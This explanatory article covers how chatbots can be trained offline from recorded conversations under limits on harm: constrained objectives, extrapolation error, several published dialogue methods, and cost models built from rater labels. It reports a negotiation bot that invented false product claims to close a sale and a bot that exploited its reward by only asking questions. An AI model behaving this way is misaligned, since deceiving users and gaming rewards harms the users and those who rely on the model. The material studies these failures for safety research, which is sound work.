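# Safety constraints in offline reinforcement learning for chatbots

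## What offline training and a safety constraint mean for a chatbot

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to favor actions that earn more reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of recorded interactions, such as help desk chat logs or replies graded by paid raters, and talks to live users only after training ends. A safety constraint adds a second score, called the cost, which measures harm, and sets a limit on it. The goal for a chatbot is to learn from past conversations how to reply as usefully as possible while keeping harm below that limit.

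### Conversation as a decision problem

The usual mathematical model for such tasks is the Markov decision process, which breaks a task into steps. At each step, the learner takes an action a in a state s and receives a reward r(s, a), and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to every action in every state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

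*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management* (Gupta, Chow and colleagues, 2023) maps conversation onto this scheme turn by turn. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the chatbot's whole next utterance, and the transition is the user's reply. The reward represents the user's satisfaction, which a classifier estimated in the experiments from the sentiment of the user's next message. Conversations lasted five turns with γ = 0.8, so the user's fifth reaction counted about 0.41 times as much as the first. A language model already has the form of a policy, since it assigns probabilities to possible next utterances given the conversation so far.

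The same conversation can also be modelled one word at a time. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), an action is a single token (a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary of 20,000, and a reward arrives only after a person has answered the finished utterance. Within an utterance, the transition is deterministic. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) defines the next state as the old text with the new token added.

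Most work on safety limits for language models uses a shorter framing, with one prompt and one reply. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, draw a prompt x from a dataset, let the model write a reply y, score the pair, and stop. The prompt may include earlier turns, but the user's next message never enters the problem. (Their algorithm still updates the model token by token, so word-level mechanics and a single-reply objective often go together.)

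If the chatbot chooses one word at a time, the number of options at each step is manageable, but a conversation has hundreds or thousands of steps, and it is hard to tell which word led the user to say thanks. If it chooses a whole utterance at each turn, there are few steps, but a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁸⁶ different twenty-token utterances, far too many to compare. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing among a small set of candidate utterances. Limiting the conversation to one prompt and one reply reduces both difficulties, but it also narrows the range of harms that the cost can measure.

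### Learning without live users

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine et al., 2020) distinguishes three ways of gathering training data. In online training, the current policy repeatedly collects new experience and learns from it. Off-policy training can also use experience from other policies, typically earlier versions of the same learner, but new data usually keep arriving. In offline training, a behaviour policy that may be unknown (human operators, an older chatbot) collects the dataset once, and no data are added afterwards. Older papers call offline training batch reinforcement learning.

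Practice conversations with live people are expensive at the scale that chatbot training needs, as Levine and colleagues point out. Offline training can instead use recorded conversations, such as those between a company's staff and its customers. It also avoids exposing people to a half-trained model, which Gupta and colleagues note can produce unwanted outputs while it experiments.

Users can also influence a chatbot's behaviour. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) described as an experiment in real-time machine learning. Microsoft withdrew it after hostile users led it to post racial slurs and sexually explicit messages. Citing press coverage from that year, Jaques and colleagues said they trained offline and tested before release because a bot can learn inappropriate behaviour from people.

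Many methods for language models fall between these definitions. Peng and colleagues, for instance, start with a fixed set of human judgments and fit networks to them. Their model writes new replies throughout training, and the networks score those replies. The public never reads the replies, so they don't endanger users, but the networks may mis-score text unlike anything the raters saw.

### Gaps in the recorded data

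An invented example shows how that risk arises. Suppose a log holds 1,000 conversations in which a user writes that she cannot sleep. In 600 of them the agent asked about her habits, and users rated the exchange 0.6 on average. In the other 400 it suggested a fixed bedtime, and the average rating was 0.5. The agent never advised doubling a dose of sleeping pills. The critic, a network that estimates the total future reward of a reply, still produces an estimate for that advice, because a neural network produces an output for any input. If that estimate is 0.9, a policy that picks the reply with the highest estimate will recommend doubling the dose.

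Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error, meaning unrealistic value estimates for combinations of state and action that the data hardly contain. Even when the errors have no upward bias, maximisation introduces one by selecting whichever action the critic happens to overrate. Online training corrects the estimate, but only after the chatbot has sent the bad advice and the user has reacted badly. Offline training has no such feedback, so the estimate is never corrected. The error also spreads to earlier turns, because the critic values each turn by its immediate reward plus γ times the best estimate for the next turn. With γ = 0.8 and no immediate reward, the turn before the pills is now worth 0.72 instead of the 0.48 that the recorded replies support.

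Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simulated hopping robot. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on identical data. Only one of the agents had collected the data, and the other did markedly worse in every trial. When they trained an agent on a million steps from an expert, it soon drifted to actions that the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. Jaques and colleagues report a similar failure in dialogue. They used plain Q-learning to train a bot on recorded chats, with a reward that included credit for asking questions, and the bot did nothing but ask questions such as "where did you say to me?". A single transcript is thin evidence, and it mixes two faults, a reward that is easy to exploit and a critic that overrates unfamiliar language. The robot experiments isolate the second fault.

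This directly affects safety, because a developer also uses a critic to estimate future cost. If the critic underestimates the cost of an unfamiliar reply, the limit will appear to hold while the chatbot does harm, and an optimiser searching for useful replies under the limit will tend to find such cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 tutorial, notes that online training can be unsafe because it explores, and offline training because it cannot verify its extrapolations.

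How much of this goes wrong depends on coverage, meaning how well the recorded data represent the prompts and replies that the trained policy will produce. Levine and colleagues start by assuming adequate coverage, but say in a footnote that they know of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy. They also show why long interactions are harder. If a learner imitates perfect examples and errs at a rate ε on familiar states, its expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow as H²ε, up to a constant factor, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more. If the learner can visit those states during training and receive the right answers there, the bound falls to Hε, again up to a constant. For ten steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, ignoring the constants, that is 1 mistake against 0.1. These are worst-case bounds, and a real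 user will often steer a conversation back to familiar states.

The need for coverage also conflicts with the wish for clean data. Jaques and colleagues removed profanities from their chat data before training, which is sensible when the aim is to keep a bot from learning them. But a cost critic needs examples of harm to recognise it, and if bad replies have been removed from the log, the critic has little basis for its estimates where they matter most.

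### Reward, cost and the limit

The constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with a cost function c(s, a) and a threshold d added. In the most common version, the first that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the problem reads:

maximise over π: E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to: E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

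Here E is the average over conversations that the policy π produces, and Σ sums over the steps t of each conversation. The discount for cost may differ from the one for reward. With one prompt and one reply, each sum has only one term, and the problem is to maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d, in the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025). Chen and colleagues allow several cost functions, each with its own budget, so a developer could set a tighter limit for dangerous instructions than for rudeness.

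Suppose the cost is 1 for every harmful turn and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. A threshold of d = 0.05 permits an average of five harmful turns per hundred conversations. It also limits the share of conversations containing any harm to 5 per cent, since that share cannot exceed the average number of harmful turns per conversation. Discounting loosens the limit. With γ = 0.8, a harmful tenth turn counts only 0.13 times as much as a harmful first turn, even though it may do just as much harm.

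A simpler method has no threshold. The developer fixes a weight w in advance and maximises reward minus w times cost. This is often not equivalent to setting a limit. Suppose a developer must release one of three chatbots. A has an average reward of 10 and an average cost of 4, B has 7 and 1, and C has 7.5 and 2. With a cost limit of d = 2, C is the right choice, because A exceeds the limit and B has a lower reward. With a penalty, C never scores highest, because A scores higher than C for any w below 1.25 and B scores higher than C for any w above 0.5.

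Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a failure of this kind for a one-variable problem and add two practical complaints. The first is that a weight has no meaning by itself, so finding a tolerable one takes repeated training. The search took seven full runs in their example of a network that had to shed half its parameters. The second concerns accountability. A developer who raises d from 0.05 to 0.10 has visibly relaxed a safety rule, but one who lowers w seems only to be tuning. This last argument is the most relevant to chatbots, because outsiders may want to know what standard a company trained for. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, and they concede that a limit met on training data may fail on new data. They favour methods that keep the threshold and adjust the weight on cost during training. In these methods the weight is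 called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ.

An average limit has a weakness of its own, which the three chatbots also expose. If the developer may send one conversation in three to A and the others to B, the average reward is 8 and the average cost exactly 2. The mixture obeys the limit and beats C, yet a third of users are talking to a chatbot with twice the permitted cost. (Mixing softens the case against penalties too: at w = 1, A and B tie, although the penalty gives no hint of the right proportions.)

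Peng and colleagues call the general problem safety compensation. In their two-prompt example, one reply has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though one of its two replies is harmful. Negative costs make this easy because an extremely safe reply can offset a harmful one. Wachi and colleagues keep costs between 0 and 1, which prevents this offsetting, but harm can still be concentrated in a few conversations.

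The alternative is to require c(x, y) ≤ d for every prompt x and every reply y that the model may give. *Safe RLHF* (2023), the method that most later work on constrained language models builds on or disputes, starts from this kind of requirement but replaces it with a limit on the average, because guaranteeing safety for all possible replies is too hard. Unless something blocks harmful strings outright, training also cannot satisfy the stricter requirement exactly, because a language model normally gives some probability, however tiny, to every string of tokens.

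Peng and colleagues approximate it by replacing each cost with max(c, 0) before averaging, so that safe replies count as zero and cannot offset unsafe ones. Their example then scores 2.5 and fails. In one experiment, they started from a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training against the average made it no safer, while training against the rectified cost reduced the number of unsafe replies. This shows that the change in objective works as intended, but the counts come from the training batches and depend on the learned cost model, so human judges might rate the replies differently.

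Wachi and colleagues catalogue intermediate forms of constraint, including a cap on average cost at each step and a cap on the probability that an unsafe state ever occurs. For a chatbot whose worst output could be lethal, the probability cap seems closer to what a developer would want to promise than a cap on average cost. But it is hard to optimise directly, and researchers mostly work with approximations.

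### Which harms one reply can reveal

All of these limits require a numerical measure of harm, which depends on how harm is framed. Four kinds of harm come up repeatedly in discussions of chatbots: abuse, dangerous instructions, encouragement of self-harm, and manipulation. Abuse is easy to score because a rater can usually recognise a slur or a threat from the reply alone. Dangerous instructions are nearly as easy to score when they appear in a single reply, but much harder when a user has split the request into many harmless-looking questions.

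A rater can recognize an explicit suggestion of self-harm from a single reply, but other encouragement of self-harm depends on context. "That sounds like the right decision" can be kind or harmful depending on what the user wrote six messages earlier, and a chatbot that agrees a little more each evening with a user's despair may never write a sentence that a rater would flag. Manipulation is mostly a pattern of flattery, then dependence, then pressure to buy or to stay. To recognize it, a rater would need to see the conversation and often to know what the user did afterwards.

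Single-reply methods can capture part of this by placing the history in the prompt, which lets a cost model score a reply in context, but they cannot include the reply's effects three turns later in its cost. Including those effects requires adding up cost over a conversation in which the user answers, as the turn-by-turn framing of Gupta and colleagues would allow. They trained their agents on a reward for user sentiment, with no cost or threshold, and in their conclusion they list enforcing safety constraints in the algorithm to prevent harmful behaviour as future work.

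## How chatbots are trained from recorded conversations

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers published four influential methods for training a chatbot offline on recorded conversations: Way Off-Policy learning, CHAI, Implicit Language Q-Learning and the mixture-of-experts dialogue manager. They differ mainly in how they handle extrapolation error, which occurs when a critic wrongly estimates the value of replies missing from the recordings. Each method keeps the chatbot close to plausible human language, but that language can still be harmful, and none of the methods sets a limit on harm. They used small models that are now far out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but their designs show where a developer could add a limit.

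### Staying close to a pretrained model

Jaques and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots on a website, recorded what people typed to them, and trained new bots on the log. They called the method Way Off-Policy learning, and the group had published an earlier version in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). It starts from a language model that has already learned ordinary conversation, in this case from Reddit. This reference model gives each possible next word a, after the text s, a probability p(a | s). The policy in training gives it a probability π(a | s). The training score for a word is then:

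r(s, a)/c + log p(a | s) − log π(a | s)

The constant c, set to 2, determines how much the reward r counts. The last two terms together, averaged over the words the policy produces, equal the negative of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

Suppose the policy gives a word a probability of 0.4. If the reference model gives it 0.2, the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69, and a reward of 1.4 offsets it. If the reference model gives it 0.0001, the penalty is 8.3, and offsetting it takes a reward of 16.6. The bot can therefore shift probability among plausible words, but gibberish is unlikely to earn enough reward to offset its penalty.

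Way Off-Policy learning also makes the critic pessimistic. Dropout is a technique that switches off a random part of a neural network. For each update, the algorithm runs the critic five times with different parts switched off and keeps the lowest estimate. A familiar reply might get five estimates between 0.48 and 0.52, and an unfamiliar one might get estimates anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9. Taking the lowest, the familiar reply wins by 0.48 to −0.1. (A critic for cost would need the opposite rule and keep the highest estimate, because the dangerous mistake there is to underestimate harm.)

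One variant, Ψ-learning, also replaces the maximum over next words with a smooth average that favours high values. This makes the estimates less sensitive to a single word whose value the critic overestimates.

The reward came from signs of satisfaction in the text. Jaques and colleagues computed 30 candidate measures, checked which were higher for replies that users had upvoted, and combined eight of them. User sentiment, user laughter, the bot's own sentiment and its questions each had a weight of 0.10. Two measures of similarity to the user's message and two of avoiding repetition each had a weight of 0.15. The discount factor was 0.5 and each step in their equations is one word, so a reward ten words away counts for about 0.1% of its full value. The bot therefore has almost no incentive to plan across turns.

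They then recruited 80 people to chat with the trained bots and rate them on five seven-point scales, so total scores can range from 5 to 35. The right-hand column below shows how much positive sentiment and laughter each bot drew from users, in standard deviations from the average.

| Bot | Total rating | Positive user reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no reinforcement learning | 16.03 | −0.04 |
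| KL penalty, Q-learning | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, Ψ-learning | 11.30 | 0.25 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.17 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with the dropout minimum only | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 | 0.01 |

The KL penalty clearly helped. The evidence for the dropout minimum is much weaker. The gain from 8.70 to 9.38 lies within the margin of error, and the total fell from 11.91 to 11.07 when the team repeated the comparison with a stronger reference model. Fujimoto and colleagues' rival method, batch-constrained Q-learning, considers only words that are likely under the reference model. Jaques and colleagues think it did badly because its critic drifted from the reference model during training and then became inaccurate on ordinary language.

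Every trained bot in the table scored below the model it started from. The trained bots repeated themselves more, perhaps because the log was small and they settled on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. Scores also depended heavily on the choice of reward. A bot trained only to avoid repetition scored 15.48, close to the reference model. The Ψ-learning bot drew the most laughter and positive sentiment, yet people rated it almost five points below the reference model. A harm score added to such a system is likely to have the same weakness, so a bot could score well on it and still cause harm.

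The researchers trained the bots offline but did not select the final versions entirely offline. As a sensible precaution, they compared versions of each bot from three stopping points in training by chatting with them before the paid raters did.

### Filtering the log and penalising toxicity

Apart from testing before release, Jaques and colleagues' main safety measure was to filter their data. They started with 46,061 pairs of user message and bot reply, and removed those with profanities, one-character responses or invalid inputs. This removed 882 pairs (1.9 per cent), not all of them for profanity, and left 45,179.

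The filter cleaned the chat log but not the reference model, which the KL penalty pulls the bot towards. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2019) reports that a model of the same design, also trained on casual Reddit conversations, swore in 1.5 per cent of its responses to 10,000 test messages. Penalising distance from such a model preserves some of its swearing even when the log is clean, so a developer who wants the KL penalty to contribute to safety has to clean the reference model too.

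The KL penalty measures how unusual a reply is, which is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. For example, when a user announces a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine, the penalty will hardly discourage the chatbot from saying "You're right", because that is such a common reply.

The appendix to the 2020 paper defines a toxicity score from a classifier that Saleh and colleagues had used. However, the score has no weight in the training reward, and Jaques and colleagues report no toxicity results for the trained bots. They noticed after training that the bots had become more polite, cheerful and supportive, and they devised counts of stock phrases, such as the supportive "You're right", to measure the change. These counts measure the bots' tone and would not detect bad advice given in a friendly tone.

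Saleh and colleagues had gone further the year before and trained a chatbot directly against toxic replies. They believed they were the first to do so with reinforcement learning in open-ended dialogue. Their classifier was trained on 160,000 online comments labeled for toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. It estimated the probability that each reply was toxic, and the bot received that probability as a negative reward.

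Their data, though, came from the bot talking to a fixed copy of itself, not from recorded conversations. Each conversation started with a sentence from the training set and ran to seven utterances in total. The bot learned from these conversations and then generated new ones. No live user was exposed to the half-trained bot, so in that respect the method was as safe as offline training. But unlike an offline learner, the bot could try a new reply and have the classifier score it.

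The training cut the share of responses with swear words to less than a third of the original 1.5 per cent. The simplest method, which adjusts the probability of each word, reduced toxicity just as well as Saleh and colleagues' more elaborate method, which also adjusts a representation of the whole utterance. They suggest that toxicity depends mostly on the choice of words. That is plausible for insults, and it also shows that the measure was narrow. Swear words are close to what the classifier had learned to detect, so counting them is not a very independent check. In one sample chat, a user called the toxicity-trained bot an idiot, and the bot replied that it spent a lot of time in its sunroom. The reply is harmless but would not help a user in distress.

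When Saleh and colleagues combined toxicity with four other rewards, they gave it a weight of 0.05, against 0.5 for avoiding repetition. They had first put all five measures on a common scale, so an improvement of one standard deviation in repetition could offset a rise of ten standard deviations in toxicity. Human raters gave the resulting bot 14.49 out of a possible 28, slightly above the untrained model's 14.27. The result suggests that reinforcement learning need not make conversation worse, but because the toxicity weight was so small, it is weak evidence of how much a strict limit on toxicity would reduce conversational quality.

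### Scoring a short list of replies

Way Off-Policy learning changes the probability of every word. A developer can also let a language model write several complete replies and train only a critic to choose among them. Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, did this for haggling over second-hand goods. Their data covered 6,682 advertisements from the website Craigslist, with negotiations between paid workers who played buyer and seller. CHAI plays the seller, and each turn works as follows:

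1. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI that the team had fine-tuned on these negotiations, writes five candidate replies with a placeholder wherever a price belongs.
2. The program draws five candidate prices.
3. The critic scores all 25 combinations of reply and price by the total future reward it expects.
4. The program picks one at random, in proportion to the exponential of its score, so a combination that scores two points higher is about 7.4 times as likely. Always picking the top score had made the replies monotonous.

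Training uses the same kind of short list. When the algorithm values a recorded turn, it looks for the best next reply only among the language model's candidates, so the critic mostly judges plausible sentences rather than arbitrary strings. Verma and colleagues also tried two additional safeguards against extrapolation error. Conservative Q-learning lowers the critic's scores for replies outside the data relative to the recorded ones. Behaviour regularisation penalises proposed prices that depart from those in the log. The three versions earned nearly the same average revenue, between 0.65 and 0.67 of the list price, so the short list seems to have provided most of the protection against extrapolation error.

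Against five simulated buyers, the conservative version of CHAI closed 88.7 per cent of its deals, compared with 32.9 per cent for the fine-tuned language model alone. The best older negotiating program closed 80.4 per cent and earned about the same revenue as CHAI. In a small study, 16 people rated the simplest version of CHAI at 15.84 out of 20 for fluency, coherence, relevance and human-likeness, and the language model alone at 12.84.

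CHAI earns 10 points for a sale at the list price, proportionally fewer for a lower price, and minus 20 if the negotiation ends in a rejection. The deduction works like a fixed penalty on a cost, with rejection as the cost. If the bot can either accept a certain sale at 70 per cent of the list price, worth 7 points, or hold out for the full price, then holding out earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, ignoring the discount factor. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 70 per cent. Verma and colleagues chose the reward to balance revenue against the number of completed deals, and it does not include honesty.

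In one sample negotiation from Verma and colleagues, the advertisement offers an iPhone in great condition, without scratches, from a seller who has upgraded to a newer model. CHAI told a human buyer that the phone came with a charger, had been used for just a month and had come new from the Apple store. None of these claims appears in the advertisement. The language model may have picked up the habit of inventing details from the paid workers, who also had to do so. But a false claim that helps to close a sale earns the same reward as a true one. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that CHAI's objective does not reward truthfulness unless someone adds a term for it, and they expect better reward design to help.

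A harm limit is easy to apply to the short list. Between steps 1 and 3, a checker could compare each complete reply with the advertisement and discard those that make unsupported claims. Alternatively, a second critic could estimate future harm, and the program could reject combinations above a threshold. Harm is more difficult to limit when a method generates replies word by word, because it is often unclear halfway through a sentence whether the whole will be false.

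But a checker can only choose from the replies the language model generates. If 80 per cent of the model's answers to some question would be untrue, and the five candidates are independent, all five will be untrue about a third of the time. The system then needs a safe reply in reserve, such as an offer to check and come back. CHAI had no such checker. Its main evaluation measured deals, revenue and how natural the bot sounded, so it cannot show whether better bargaining came with more false statements.

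### Learning values only from recorded replies

While CHAI trains, its critic still has to value candidates that nobody ever sent. Implicit Q-learning avoids this. Gupta and colleagues, who adapted it for open-ended conversation, train two networks. Q(s, a) estimates the future reward of a recorded reply a in conversation s, and V(s) estimates how well a good reply could do in that conversation. To fit V, the algorithm minimises a lopsided squared error:

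τ (Q − V)² if Q is above V, and (1 − τ)(Q − V)² if it is below

With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded replies. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded reply. The algorithm then trains Q(s, a) to match the immediate reward plus γ times V at the next turn. Both calculations use only recorded replies.

In the earlier example of the user who cannot sleep, the average ratings were 0.6 for 600 of the replies and 0.5 for the other 400. With these ratings as the Q values, V is 0.56 for τ = 0.5 and 0.593 for τ = 0.9. The critic's value for the advice to double a dose of sleeping pills may still be too high, but this no longer affects training because no agent in the log gave that advice.

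The method can go badly wrong if a few agents did recommend a double dose. Suppose ten of the 1,000 replies did so, grateful users rated them 0.9, and the other 990 divide as before. With τ = 0.9, V barely moves, to 0.598. With τ = 0.99, it rises from 0.599 to 0.73, because V now follows the best-rated replies even when they are rare. Filtering is therefore a more useful safety measure for this algorithm than for Way Off-Policy learning, because removing ten harmful but highly rated replies changes the critic's target. The filter has to recognise those replies, though, and a search for profanity would miss a polite recommendation to take more pills.

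Extrapolation error also occurs when the chatbot talks to users. In Gupta and colleagues' version, Q scores new candidate replies during the conversation, and some will be unlike anything in the log. Scoring errors can no longer spread through training, but a single one can still make the chatbot send the wrong reply. A harm limit that affected only training would not prevent this, so a developer would want to check the candidates during conversations too.

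In 2022, Snell and colleagues adapted implicit Q-learning to language models as Implicit Language Q-Learning, and in one experiment they included the toxicity of Reddit comments in the reward. This made a harm score part of offline training, whereas Saleh and colleagues had needed newly generated conversations. The score was still part of a reward to maximise, and the finished model did not have to meet any threshold. Each Reddit comment is also a single piece of text, so such an experiment cannot show whether the method would control harm that develops over several turns.

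### Choosing among experts

The mixture-of-experts dialogue manager of Gupta and colleagues returns to the short list of candidate replies, but makes it longer and more varied. They first train a base language model that turns the conversation into a numerical summary and writes a reply from it. From this model they derive nine "experts", each trained to write replies with a particular character, such as empathy, optimism, sorrow, questioning or rage. The experts learn only to show that character in the next reply, and a separate dialogue manager does the planning. At each turn the ten models write five candidates each, and the manager scores all 50 and picks one at random, with higher-scoring replies more likely to be chosen.

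This structure makes offline learning easier because there are only ten experts to choose from. One of the specialised algorithms identifies the expert that would most probably have written each recorded reply, then learns the value of choosing that expert. It can then find the best expert for the next turn by comparing ten values. A second algorithm keeps a separate critic for each expert and chooses the expert rated highest, and a third applies implicit Q-learning to the experts' candidate replies.

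To test the managers, Gupta and colleagues had another language model, DialoGPT, play the user for five turns and measured its sentiment. They trained one set of bots on film dialogue and one on casual Reddit conversations. The best standard offline method was implicit Q-learning, which scored 1.47 on film dialogue and 4.25 on Reddit. The best specialised algorithms reached 3.62 and 4.65. (With a discount factor of 0.8 and rewards of at most 1, five turns cannot add up to more than 3.36, so the published totals may leave out the discount.)

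A learner that ignored the future and maximised only the user's next reaction scored 1.3 on film dialogue and 4.3 on Reddit, about as well as implicit Q-learning. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the standard offline methods may not have been planning ahead. This matters for safety because a critic that cannot predict rewards over five turns is unlikely to predict harm over fifty. Gupta and colleagues take the specialised algorithms' higher scores as a sign that these did plan ahead. They may be right, but the specialised algorithms also learned from ten experts, while the standard methods trained with replies from the base model alone, so some of the gain may come from variety rather than foresight.

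The safeguards of Way Off-Policy learning did poorly here. Gupta and colleagues tried versions with a KL penalty and with several pessimistic critics, which scored only −0.07 and 0.21 on film dialogue. They suspect that the two techniques made the manager too cautious. If the techniques mainly prevent gibberish, that would explain the difference from the 2020 results, because here the language models already supplied fluent candidates. Caution about unfamiliar text can therefore lower scores, and a developer who hopes it will also prevent harm would need to measure harm separately.

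In a test with 80 human raters, the best specialised manager scored 0.88 for fluency and 0.76 for improving the user's sentiment, compared with 0.84 and 0.72 for implicit Q-learning. These gaps are small relative to the spread of the ratings, so the advantage in simulation has not clearly carried over to people.

Since the reward was the user's sentiment, the manager should seldom choose the rage expert, but no rule prevented it from doing so. A developer could remove that expert or limit how often the manager may use it. Either restriction would be easy to enforce and to explain to outsiders, but it would control tone more than harm. A cheerful expert can still encourage a dangerous plan, and rewarding the manager for pleasing the user favors such replies. A limit on harm would have to apply to the content and likely consequences of each candidate reply.

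How well such a limit works depends partly on the length of the list. If each candidate independently has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, a list of five contains a harmful reply about 5 per cent of the time, and a list of 50 about 39 per cent. The longer list helps if the estimate of harm is accurate, because it almost always contains a safe reply that is also useful. If the estimate is poor, the manager has many more chances to pick a harmful reply that looks safe.

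## How harm is turned into a number the algorithm can limit

For language models, researchers usually measure harm with a cost model, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs one number. They train it on human raters' judgements, so they first have to decide what to ask the raters.

### What raters record

Raters can label a reply safe or unsafe, pick the more harmful of two replies to the same prompt, or name the kind of harm, such as violence or a breach of privacy. With safe or unsafe labels, raters judge each reply on its own, but an insult and a bomb recipe get the same label. A comparison shows which reply is more harmful but not whether either is safe, since both may be dangerous or both harmless. Categories let a developer set a separate limit for each kind of harm, though the categories often overlap.

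In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected all three kinds of label. They took the opening questions from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. Raters checked each pair of question and answer against 14 categories of harm, including self-harm, hate speech and drugs or weapons, and labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the replies to each question separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe reply had to be placed above every unsafe one.

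The raters judged question and answer together. If someone asks how to steal from a shop and the chatbot answers that theft is illegal and has serious consequences, the pair counts as safe. A classifier that scores each sentence for toxicity, like the one Saleh and colleagues used, cannot take into account how the answer relates to the question.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) followed with a larger dataset from the same university. Language models wrote 77.6 per cent of the dataset's prompts, and an AI system helped the raters. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) identifies that system as GPT-4.

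| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Different question-and-answer pairs | 99,734 | 265,000 |
| Source of replies | Alpaca-7B (first release) | Three Alpaca models with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| Raters | More than 70 people | 28 people with AI assistance |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19, each with up to three levels of severity |

The newer categories include mental manipulation and psychological harm, both of which matter for chatbots. The severity scale suits them less well. Minor harm is harm that people can handle themselves, moderate harm needs professional or government help, and severe harm affects whole groups. A reply that contributed to one person's suicide could therefore count as moderate, so the developer of a companion chatbot would probably want a different scale.

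### Why helpfulness and harm get separate labels

Suppose a user asks how to make methamphetamine, and one reply gives accurate instructions while another refuses. The first reply is more helpful but also more harmful. A rater who has to pick the better reply must weigh helpfulness against harm, and another rater may weigh them differently.

*Safe RLHF* compared asking raters for one overall preference with asking them to judge helpfulness and safety separately, using replies from its first round of training. Raters agreed with each other 61.65 per cent of the time on overall preference, 69 per cent on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90 per cent of the separate judgements but fewer than 80 per cent of the combined ones. Separate questions help, although two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time.

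Separate labels may also produce better chatbots. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues trained three Alpaca models on each kind of label and compared them with the original models. The second Alpaca model won 94 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness with separate labels, against 88.6 per cent with combined labels. For the first Alpaca model, the figures were almost equal, at 86.5 and 86.1 per cent. However, only the models with separate labels were trained with a constrained algorithm, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the labels alone.

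Setting a limit on harm requires separate labels for harmfulness and helpfulness. A low combined score could mean that a reply is harmful or merely unhelpful, so a developer cannot use it to set the limit.

### From labels to a cost

Most cost models use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores. If C(x, y) is the cost of reply y to prompt x, then the probability that a rater judges y more harmful than another reply y′ is:

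σ(C(x, y) − C(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the two costs are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 raises it to 73 per cent and a gap of 2 to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of their probabilities.

*Safe RLHF* adds the safe and unsafe labels by means of an imaginary reply that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Calling a reply unsafe then amounts to judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, which has probability σ(C(x, y) − 0). Calling it safe is the opposite judgement, with probability σ(−C(x, y)). Nobody has to write the imaginary reply, because only its cost enters the formula. For a pair in which raters judged y₁ more harmful than y₂, the loss is:

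−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(x, y₂))

Here s is +1 for a reply labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term trains the network to identify which reply is worse, and the other two train it to score each reply above or below zero according to its label. The formula does not include severity levels, so the network can learn only from the comparisons that one unsafe reply is far worse than another.

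An experiment with BeaverTails suggests that the comparisons are useful. Ji and colleagues trained one chatbot with this kind of cost model and two others with a set of 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. GPT-4 then compared each chatbot's replies with those of the original Alpaca-7B. On harmlessness, the chatbot with the comparison-based cost won 82.57 per cent of the time. The chatbot whose cost was the highest of the 14 probabilities won 64.5 per cent of the time, and the one whose cost was their average won 59.07 per cent. Averaging can give a harmful reply a low cost. For example, a reply with a 0.98 probability of harm in one category and zero in the other 13 gets a cost of only 0.07.

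### Why comparisons cannot fix the limit

A cost model trained only on comparisons cannot support an absolute limit, however many comparisons it sees. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, give the reason. If someone adds a number b(x) to the score of every reply to prompt x, all the gaps between those replies stay the same, and so do all the predicted comparisons. But the scores themselves change, and an absolute threshold applies to the scores. (Latham and Moharrami discuss a minimum level of welfare for a protected group, but the same argument applies to a maximum level of harm.)

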